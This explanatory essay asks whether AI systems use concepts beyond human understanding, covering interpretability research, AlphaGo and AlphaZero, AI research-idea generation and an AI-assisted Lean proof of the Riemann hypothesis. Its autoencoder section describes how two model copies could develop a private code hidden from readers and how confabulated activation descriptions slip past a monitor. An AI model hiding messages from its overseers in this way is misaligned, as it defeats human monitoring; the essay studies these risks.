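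Recognising a pattern is also different from understanding it. For example, anyone can understand the rule that a string must contain as many b's as a's, even though nobody could check a string of a billion letters by eye.

Yampolskiy also argues from the limits of compression that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and understandable. A bank's model might weigh a hundred facts about a loan applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is not fully accurate, while one that lists all hundred with their weights just copies the model. He bases his conclusion on a counting argument, which proves that no method can shorten every possible string without losing information.

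The proof shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but it doesn't show that the decisions people care about are among them. Newton's laws summarise a vast number of observations in a few lines. Yampolskiy requires an explanation to be 100% accurate, which would rule out most explanations doctors and engineers give. He also says another AI would face the same problem, so this limit, like the one set by a table of arbitrary outcomes, is not specific to humans.

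### More steps than the universe has time for

Yampolskiy's better point is about quantity, which computer scientists study in complexity theory. This theory describes how the time and memory a task needs grow with the task's size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that it can clarify debates about minds and machines that have relied on the older question of what is computable at all.

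*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) introduces complexity with the example of housing 400 philosophers at a conference. There are beds for only 100, and some pairs refuse to stay in the same building. There are more than 10^96 ways to choose the 100 guests, and a computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered almost none. It is easy to check whether a proposed guest list works, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind.

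Mathematicians can prove that some tasks have no shortcut. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so 64 discs take at least 2^64 − 1 moves. At one move a second, that is about 585 billion years, more than 40 times the age of the universe. A player a million times faster could handle only about 20 more discs in the same time.

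Yet a child can understand the solution, even though nobody will ever finish the puzzle. To move 64 discs, you move the top 63 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the 63 on top of it. You move the 63 the same way, and so on down to one. Deutsch made a related point to Patel about a law of physics that contained an undecidable function. People could not calculate all the function's values, but they could still study its properties.

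A machine could do many tasks that one person could not. A person who did one operation a second for eighty years, without sleeping, would do about 2.5 billion operations. A computer that does a million billion operations a second does 400,000 times as many in one second. If an idea had no explanation much shorter than the computation that produced it, a machine could use the idea but no person could follow the reasons for it.

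The same distinction came up in a public dispute in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a leading AI researcher, called the generality of human intelligence an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they cannot search through enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Both can be right, because a person could search through the same moves as a chess computer, but not within the time limit of a game.

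LeCun has another argument that Turing's result does not answer. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports his remark that the problems people can imagine are only the problems people can imagine. A person could run a program that solved a kind of problem people cannot imagine and never learn what it was.

Universality, then, means that a person could carry out any of a machine's calculations given enough time, though some would take longer than a human lifetime. It doesn't show that a person could understand them all, because Deutsch's further claim that people can grasp every explanation is still a conjecture. Knowing that a calculation is too long rather than impossible doesn't help a doctor who has to decide this week whether to follow an AI system's advice. It matters more to researchers. If people could never understand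 an idea, there would be no point in looking for a way to explain it, but if the only obstacle is length, a shorter explanation would remove it. Some enormous computations have a short explanation, as the Tower of Hanoi does. Others may have none, and Turing's theorem gives no way to tell which kind a machine has carried out.

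## Do today's AI systems think with concepts that humans lack?

Researchers can look inside a machine for evidence of whether its reasoning relies on ideas that people could follow, which Turing's theorem can't settle. They can record every number that a language model computes, change any of them and see how the output changes, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They have found much activity that matches no single word, but nobody has confirmed a case of a model using a concept that people cannot understand.

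### What "alien" means

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who call AI alien may be making quite different claims. One is that its abilities are alien, which is mostly what Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, means in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from repeating a simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power, so we should not expect its strengths to match ours. A system may surpass people at some tasks and not at others, which makes it hard to say how capable it is. But it could do all this with concepts that people share, just as a calculator beats everyone at long division using only school arithmetic.

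A system's goals could also be alien. On one hypothesis, nicknamed the Shoggoth view after a monster in horror fiction, the helpful assistant that users talk to is a character played by an underlying model with its own goals. Those goals might be bizarre but easy to state and understand, such as turning every lake purple. An idea can also be alien merely because people were unlikely to think of it, even if they understand it at once when they hear it.

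Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a stronger claim, that a model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these "xeno-representations". Only this claim bears on whether machines have thoughts beyond human understanding.

### More properties than descriptions

They define three sets. M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can relate to their own concepts, such as a place, a mood or whether a sentence is true. X is the rest of M. The question is whether X contains anything.

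Their formal argument is about counting. At any point in its processing, a model has an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A property is any way of dividing the possible states into two groups, such as those in which the model represents Paris and those in which it doesn't. If the numbers could have endless decimal places, there would be infinitely many states. Descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, are finite strings of symbols, so someone could put them all in a numbered list, starting with the shortest.

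The mathematician Georg Cantor showed why such a list must leave some properties out. We can choose an endless series of states, number them as well, and define a property that state 1 has exactly when description 1 does not apply to it, state 2 has exactly when description 2 does not apply to it, and so on. This property differs from the one in description 1 at state 1, from the one in description 2 at state 2, and so on, so no description on the list picks it out.

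Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states, N. A property can include or leave out each state, so there are 2^N properties. Ten on-off switches, for example, have 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. Every property can be described by listing the states it includes, but most have no description much shorter than that list.

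The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that X contains anything. M includes only the properties that a model uses, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary divisions that no model tracks. Ten light switches have the same 309-digit number of properties, and nobody thinks they have concepts. Ten neurons that can each fire or stay silent also have that number of properties, so the count can't distinguish machines from brains.

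The infinite version could not produce an example, because a trained model is a finite program and anything it uses has a finite description. If part of the model responds to certain states, "the states to which this part responds" describes them exactly. Pierucci and colleagues count descriptions of this sort. But a person may learn nothing from such a description, just as the man in Searle's room learned no Chinese from the rulebook. Any obstacle would be in understanding the property, which counting descriptions doesn't measure.

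### How to recognise a missing concept

Pierucci and colleagues treat the existence of xeno-representations as an experimental question and propose three criteria. Researchers would need to find the same pattern of activity repeatedly in different contexts. Changing the pattern would have to alter the model's behaviour in a specific way that random changes of the same size did not. Attempts to interpret the pattern would have to keep giving weak or conflicting answers. The paper reports no confirmed case, and its examples are hypothetical.

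One hypothetical pattern inside a model responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that sets up an ending and then avoids it, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person would say that all of these upset an expectation, but the model might be tracking something more precise that "upset expectation" describes only roughly.

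People might still be able to learn the more precise concept from enough examples, since the concepts available to people change over time. A machine that tracked entropy in 1800 would have had a concept with no human counterpart, but physics students now learn it in a few weeks. Confirming that an AI system uses a concept that humans currently lack would therefore not show that humans are unable to learn it.

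Researchers may keep finding familiar concepts in AI models because they mostly look for those. Their methods usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search the model for a matching pattern. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the physicist Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. Methods that begin with the model's own activity provide stronger evidence, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two such methods in 2026.

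### Reading words from the middle of a computation

Pachocki reports that recent models can do much more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes these methods more important. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to find which words a pattern of activity inside a model tends to make it say later.

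Suppose a researcher slightly raises one number in a token's list at one of the model's middle layers. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final lists for that token and later ones. If raising the fifth number by 0.01 raises the eighth number in a final list by 0.03, the ratio of the second change to the first is 3. A Jacobian is a table of these ratios for every such pair of numbers.

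The table for a single text mixes a pattern's general effects with effects specific to that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one table, J, for each layer. To read a new list, h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such activity makes the model more likely to output at some point, though not necessarily next.

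For example, a Claude model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, and the answer changed as predicted in 70% of cases for two of the three models and 54% for the smallest. The model sometimes follows the same steps a pupil would. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

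Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of a model's activity these word patterns make up. About 25 patterns are active at a time, and the researchers call the space of such combinations the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity, a measure of how much that activity differs from one place in a text to another. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives the figure as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity.

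Most of the activity that represents an ordinary, nameable concept also falls outside the J-space, so the other nine-tenths need not consist of thoughts with no human equivalent. The researchers recorded the activity just before the model answered requests of the form "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Typically only 6–7% of the variance in what remained lay in the J-space.

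The small J-space part of the pattern has most of the influence on what the model can report. In one test, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers tried to replace its choice with another item. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. After they removed the strongest word patterns, the model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but it lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that needed several silent steps.

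Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into many recurring patterns, to see what lies outside the J-space. The patterns they found there were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. One responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to the variable in a piece of code that counts down. Neither has a one-word name, but a short phrase can describe each. However, an automated system wrote these descriptions, and a description can fit the examples without capturing everything the pattern does.

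Some readings made no sense to the researchers. These could be noise, concepts that need more than one token, or content the researchers failed to recognise. The lens shows only single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and a reader who didn't guess the rest might mistake it for an unfamiliar concept. The unreadable patterns are a reasonable place to look for concepts that humans lack, but nobody has yet studied them systematically.

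### Measuring a line without counting

A model can also do a familiar task in a way that people would not expect. Continuing a text with lines of a fixed width, like a newspaper column, requires knowing how long the current line is and whether the next word will fit. A person would look at the page or count the characters. A language model has no page to look at, and it reads tokens of varying length rather than letters.

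Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages of this kind to continue. Claude broke the lines at about the right place, but no number words appeared in the lens. The researchers then replaced the patterns for any count in the forties with those for the corresponding count in the sixties, and the line break did not move. The model was therefore measuring the line with something other than the patterns for number words.

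Next they asked how long a line was. Number words now appeared at twenty positions in the text. The model answered 46, but with the same swap it answered 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered F, as in "forty", and with the swap, S, as in "sixty". The results were similar across eleven passages.

So the model measured the line without using anything like the word "forty-six", but produced the word when a question required it. People do something similar when they catch a ball, because they estimate its speed well without using a number. The model's method is strange, but it was measuring length, which is an entirely human concept.

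Weekdays are another example. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others, who found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle and use it in calculations. On such a circle, counting four days forward from Friday means moving four-sevenths of the way around, to Tuesday. Few people would work it out that way, but anyone who can read a clock can follow the method.

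### Translating a whole state into English

A list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts fit together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and describes them in English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

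A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average list, and 1 means it rebuilds every list perfectly. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8. These scores don't show that 60–80% of what goes on at that point in the model can be put into English, or that the rest cannot.

The missing 20–40% may still be expressible in words. Scores were still rising slowly as training continued, and a description of a few short paragraphs may leave things out. The score also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the description is true, because the basic training goal doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Training could in principle produce a private code between the two copies, in which "the weather is fine" means "send money". To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the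 verbalizer for drifting away from that style.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a readable description might identify a state without explaining it. Similarly, the number on a cloakroom ticket is enough to find the right coat but gives no information about its colour.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this worry. A scoring model picked the true description of a state in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same state with one, two or four false claims, the scoring model picked the true one only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More training doesn't solve the problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and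 colleagues (2026) found that as training goes on, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also contain more unsupported details.

Some descriptions have passed a stricter test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activity at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity. When this change was strong enough, the model's most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The change worked only about half the time, but even that success rate would be hard to explain if the description were unrelated to the model's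 plan.

The method can also reveal knowledge that a model fails to report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. In one test, the model had to identify a writer's native language from an essay in English. Across the tests, it usually did better when it read descriptions of its own internal activity than when it read the text itself. The hidden knowledge in the essay test was something any language teacher would understand.

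The method is limited as a way to find concepts that humans lack, though, because the verbalizer always writes in English. If a pattern had no English equivalent, the verbalizer would probably produce the nearest English phrase, which would look much like an ordinary mistake. The unsupported details that Lek and colleagues counted are probably mostly mistakes, but a reader who has only the description can't tell a mistake from a bad translation.

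### Reasons to expect likeness

The simplest reason to expect language models to share human concepts is that they learn mostly from human writing. A model predicts text better if it tracks the same things the writers did, such as who is speaking, whether they are angry and which country Paris is in. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should create a large overlap between human concepts and those of the models. But training favours any pattern that improves the predictions, including ones that nobody has named.

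AI and human concepts might also be alike because both come from the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models tend toward the same statistical picture of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. Researchers can test this by comparing which things each model treats as similar. If a text model and an image model both place cats close to dogs and far from bridges, their pictures match. If all good learners end up with much the same picture, human brains might have it too.

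Later work by Fabian Gröger and two colleagues weakened the hypothesis. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger's team corrected the similarity scores for model size and found much less evidence that models agree on the overall arrangement, though they still agreed about close neighbours. Two models might agree that cats are most like dogs but disagree about whether animals as a whole are closer to plants or to machines. Models could therefore differ from one another, and perhaps from people, in how they relate distant subjects. The pattern that links promises, cadences and legal exceptions would be an example of such a difference.

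Comparisons with brains are more direct. Researchers can give a person and a model the same sentences or pictures and test whether the model's activity predicts the person's brain activity. One hypothesis is that features shared by many separately trained networks are more likely to match human brain responses than features found in only one network. In research on smell, a neural network learned a map of odours that places molecules with similar smells close together. The same map predicted smell receptor responses, brain activity and behaviour in distantly related animals.

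Agreement of this kind doesn't show that people understand what the systems agree on, because two models could share a distinction that no person has noticed. Even a perfect match between a model and a human brain wouldn't show that people understand the shared concepts, because brains use many distinctions that their owners can't explain. Native speakers of English say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", but few of them can state the rule. They can learn it, though, and people might learn a model's unnamed concepts in the same way.

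Given the evidence that AI systems' concepts resemble human ones, it is less surprising that researchers can describe the patterns they have managed to read so far. But a model could share nearly all its concepts with people and still use a few that they lack. The evidence is also strongest for subjects that people write about a lot. A system that learns by playing a game against itself, without human examples, is much less likely to divide up the world as people do.

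## Can people learn ideas that machines discovered in games and science?

Board games are a good test of whether people can learn what a machine has discovered, because a program can find strong moves that nobody taught it and players can see whether those moves win. The best-known case comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

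### Move 37

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played a "shoulder hit" elsewhere, placing a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players knew this move well, but not on the fifth line from the edge. *Move 37*, a web page about the game, explains that traditional theory considered stones there too high to secure territory and too low to build influence.

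*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reports that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report in which the European champion Fan Hui said, "It's not a human move." About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win.

Players soon began to explain the move. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) pointed out that AlphaGo had already made a move nearby that professionals usually save for much later. Move 37 made those earlier stones work together, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. Fan Hui and two top professionals then analysed the whole match, and DeepMind published their commentaries that September. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo,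 a later program, would have played the same move after making one other exchange.

Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same odds for Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, so a human can find a move that humans are very unlikely to play.

Explaining a move after the game is easier than finding the next one. If players learned something general from AlphaGo, they should also have improved in positions that no program had shown them.

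### How human Go changed

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move KataGo preferred. If those chances were 52% and 55%, the human move lost 3 percentage points and scored 97 out of 100.

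The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. The researchers marked the "novel" move in each game, the first that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in the records. Other moves improved by 0.60 points on average, and novel moves improved by 0.52 points more than that. Novel moves had previously scored 0.61 points lower than the rest, so the gap shrank to about 0.09. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that "no move is impossible to play anymore" (Google DeepMind, 2017).

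Players seem to have learned something they could apply for themselves, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred move. Memorisation may still explain some of the improvement, because a memorised pattern can help in a similar position.

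The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

After losing to a newer version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go" (*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, 2019). The record of opening moves suggests that he was too harsh. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Players' choice of the first two moves shifted noticeably in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared.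 Programs trained without any human games had arrived at much the same openings as people.

Beheim adds that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and totally alien to those of the feudal era. Both groups had the same kind of brain as Lee Sedol, so how strange a machine's play looks depends partly on what people have already learned. That limit comes from their circumstances rather than their biology.

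### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go players learned from AI by studying its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these numbers to compare sequences of moves.

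*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although its training included no human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, the search produced a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers recorded the numbers in one of the network's layers at every step of each line. They then looked for a set of weights, one for each number, that would give the preferred line a higher score than the worse lines at every step. (The score had to be lower if the plan worked by avoiding something.)

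To score a position, you multiply each number by its weight and add the results. Suppose there were only two numbers, 5 and 2 in the preferred line and 3 and 2 in a worse one. Weights of 1 and 0 would work, because they give the preferred line the higher score, 5 to 3. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and many sets of weights might work, so the method uses the set with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. That set is a candidate concept, and other positions that fit it can serve as puzzles.

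Many candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To check whether a concept could be taught, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained the student on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Fifty passes through a small set of puzzles could get a student as far as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training did, so these concepts were much easier to learn than to discover.

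The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match at every number of patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A concept that people know but rarely use could also pass, so "novel" here means unusual in human games.

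The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then took part (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, preprint). Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

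Together, the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. One player went from 0 correct out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. The players' scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's shelter, so White could later sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance had changed. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

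Another concept involved giving up material for space, sometimes leaving the king less safe than usual. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. The preprint suggests that the concept may be hard to learn or that people may need more examples to learn it.

With four players and four puzzles per concept at each stage, the study was too small to show whether people could not learn a concept or its puzzles happened to be hard. It also had no comparison group of human players, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect surprising moves. With AI students, the researchers did compare training on a concept's puzzles with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to expect surprising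 moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

It is also unclear how well the players understood what they had learned. The researchers have no exact names for the concepts and describe one only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The grandmasters could give reasons for particular moves, but a player can find more of AlphaZero's moves without knowing what those moves have in common.

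The teachability filter is the main obstacle to a wider conclusion. It would have removed any concept that even AlphaZero's earlier versions could not learn from examples, before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. Most of the discarded candidates were probably not mysterious, since many represented known ideas or applied to only one position. The study shows that people can probably learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but it cannot show that they can learn all of it.

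### Research ideas that nobody is likely to propose

In science, a machine may reach the same idea as people, but faster. Hassabis describes an AI system that analysed decades of papers and arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. People could understand the hypothesis because they had already thought of it.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tries to find research directions that make sense but that current researchers are unlikely to pursue. An AI model broke the methods of 16,068 papers about language models into short statements, such as the observation that one artificial neuron can respond to both text and dog faces. The researchers then grouped similar statements from different papers into 273 "idea atoms".

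They trained one model to estimate coherence, which is whether a set of atoms could plausibly appear together in a paper. Another model used the work of 39,791 authors to estimate availability, which is whether any group of researchers was in a position to propose the combination. The system ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms, favouring high coherence and low availability. A language model then turned the top 300 into short proposals.

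To test the rankings, the team rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and ranked 1,143,135 combinations. Of these, 2,424 appeared in papers from 2025. Ranking by coherence alone put 762 of the 2,424 in the top 10,000, compared with about 21 expected by chance, but only 29 of the 762 had not appeared in any earlier paper. Giving some weight to low availability reduced the total to 453 but raised the number of new combinations to 40, about three times the number expected by chance.

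An idea succeeds in this test only if human researchers publish it within a year, which shows that it was available to somebody. When low availability had 90% of the weight, the top 10,000 ideas included none of the 2025 combinations. Those 10,000 ideas might be ahead of their time or just bad, and one year of papers cannot show which.

Ten people with postgraduate training also rated proposals without knowing how each had been produced. The system's ideas and those of Anthropic's Claude both scored 4.03 for overall quality, but random combinations were close behind at 3.75. The system had a clearer advantage in variety. By one measure, its 300 ideas amounted to 225 distinct ones, compared with 57 when Claude produced each idea separately. Most of the other evidence about quality comes from AI judges, and two of the authors co-founded the company that funded the work. The system can only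 recombine ideas that people have already published, so it was unlikely to produce one they couldn't understand.

### Looking for what people cannot learn

The evidence from games supports the claim that machines can find ideas that people could not discover unaided. Go is the best case, because people had played it for more than 2,500 years and professionals had improved little in the decades before AlphaGo, though they might still have found the same ideas eventually. Artiles and colleagues offer weaker support, since people did reach the ideas that passed their test. None of these cases shows an idea that people cannot understand or a claim that they cannot check. Some grandmasters failed to learn some concepts, but they had studied only a few examples, and only briefly.

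A better experiment would look for failures instead of filtering them out. Researchers could use the tests that Pierucci and colleagues proposed for language models, and keep any pattern that recurs and affects AlphaZero's play, even if nobody could say what it meant. They would then try to teach each pattern to several kinds of neural network. If only earlier versions of AlphaZero could learn a pattern, it might be a quirk of AlphaZero's design. If very different networks learned it quickly and played better as a result, it would probably reflect something real about chess.

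Strong players would study the same concepts for months with human teachers, and could look up AlphaZero's reply to any move. A comparison group would study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions for the same length of time. The final test would include positions where a concept seems to apply but fails, and players would have to find the moves and explain their choices.

The most interesting concepts would be those that very different networks learned easily but people still could not use or explain. Players who were improving slowly might just need more time. If they made no progress with any teacher or method, that would be much stronger evidence than anything found so far that an idea was beyond human understanding, although a better explanation might still succeed. Patterns that no other network could learn would be harder to judge, because researchers would know only that AlphaZero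 played worse without them.

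## Has AI produced mathematics that nobody can understand?

Chess players can test AlphaZero's ideas only by seeing whether they win games, but mathematicians have a stricter test. They can write a proof in a computer language such as Lean, and a program can check every step, even if no person has followed the argument. A machine can therefore give people a result that they know is true but can't explain. This happened in November 2026 with the most famous open problem in mathematics.

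### The Riemann proof

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number. For a million, the estimate is off by only about 130. If Riemann's hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number.

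Riemann put this in terms of the zeta function. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. He thought that every input that makes the function zero, apart from one well-understood family, has a real part of exactly one half. Almost nobody doubted him, and according to Understanding AI, mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if he was right.

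Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working on the problem with an internal version of Claude on 6 October 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me".

On 20 November he posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The next day, the organisations that coordinate Lean and its main library announced that the proof was correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran it through checkers that others had written independently of Lean. One accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

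In a footnote, Alpöge said that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the proof Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he admitted that the page count was a joke (Techno-Science, 2026). He also conceded that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

### Sixteen years of reading, or one month

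Reading 17 million lines at ten seconds each, for eight hours every day, would take about 16 years. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter versions. One, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. At the same speed, the first would take three and a half months to read and the second less than a month.

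ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* recounts that volunteers had already tried to shrink the original. They found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established theories that were not yet in Lean's main library. When the volunteers deleted everything that the final theorem didn't use, the proof shrank by only about 8%, and their version never ran successfully.

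Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead. They replaced each definition with what it stood for, which gave them one long, flat argument. They looked for steps to simplify, then packed the result back into definitions. This exposed repetition that had been hard to see across thousands of files. A few parts needed completely different arguments.

The smallest version is about 230 times shorter than the original and proves the same results. Much of the difficulty must have been length, because if the original had depended on 17 million separate insights, five days of rewriting could not have removed nearly all of them.

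Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and specialists have understood his proof for decades. Claude recently finished a Lean version of the theorem in eleven days, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives its length as about fourteen million lines. Since Claude can write millions of lines about mathematics that people already understand, the length of the Riemann proof is not evidence that it contains an alien idea.

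### Why short code can still be unexplained

A mathematician who spent a month reading the 76,000 lines, at about ten seconds a line, might still not know why the hypothesis is true, because a dense line of code takes far longer than that to understand. A single line of Lean can also make the software work out a stretch of algebra by itself, so shortening a proof may remove steps a reader needs. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the new versions, and ITHome reported that no mathematician had read them through.

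Even a proof with every step written out can leave a reader dissatisfied. Consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always add up to a square. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and adding 7 makes 16. The proof takes one line of algebra. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Many people accept this but see the reason only when they draw it. You can turn a three-by-three square of dots into a four-by-four square by adding seven dots along two adjacent sides and around the corner between them.

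Research proofs have the same problem on a larger scale. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes what the mathematician Terence Tao calls the "penumbra" of a proof. A person who has worked on a problem for months knows which routes failed and which steps are technicalities, and writes the paper with that in mind. In a file of code, the step on which the whole argument depends can look just like one that tidies up an equation. Only one of the more than 175,000 files in the original Riemann proof contained any comments.

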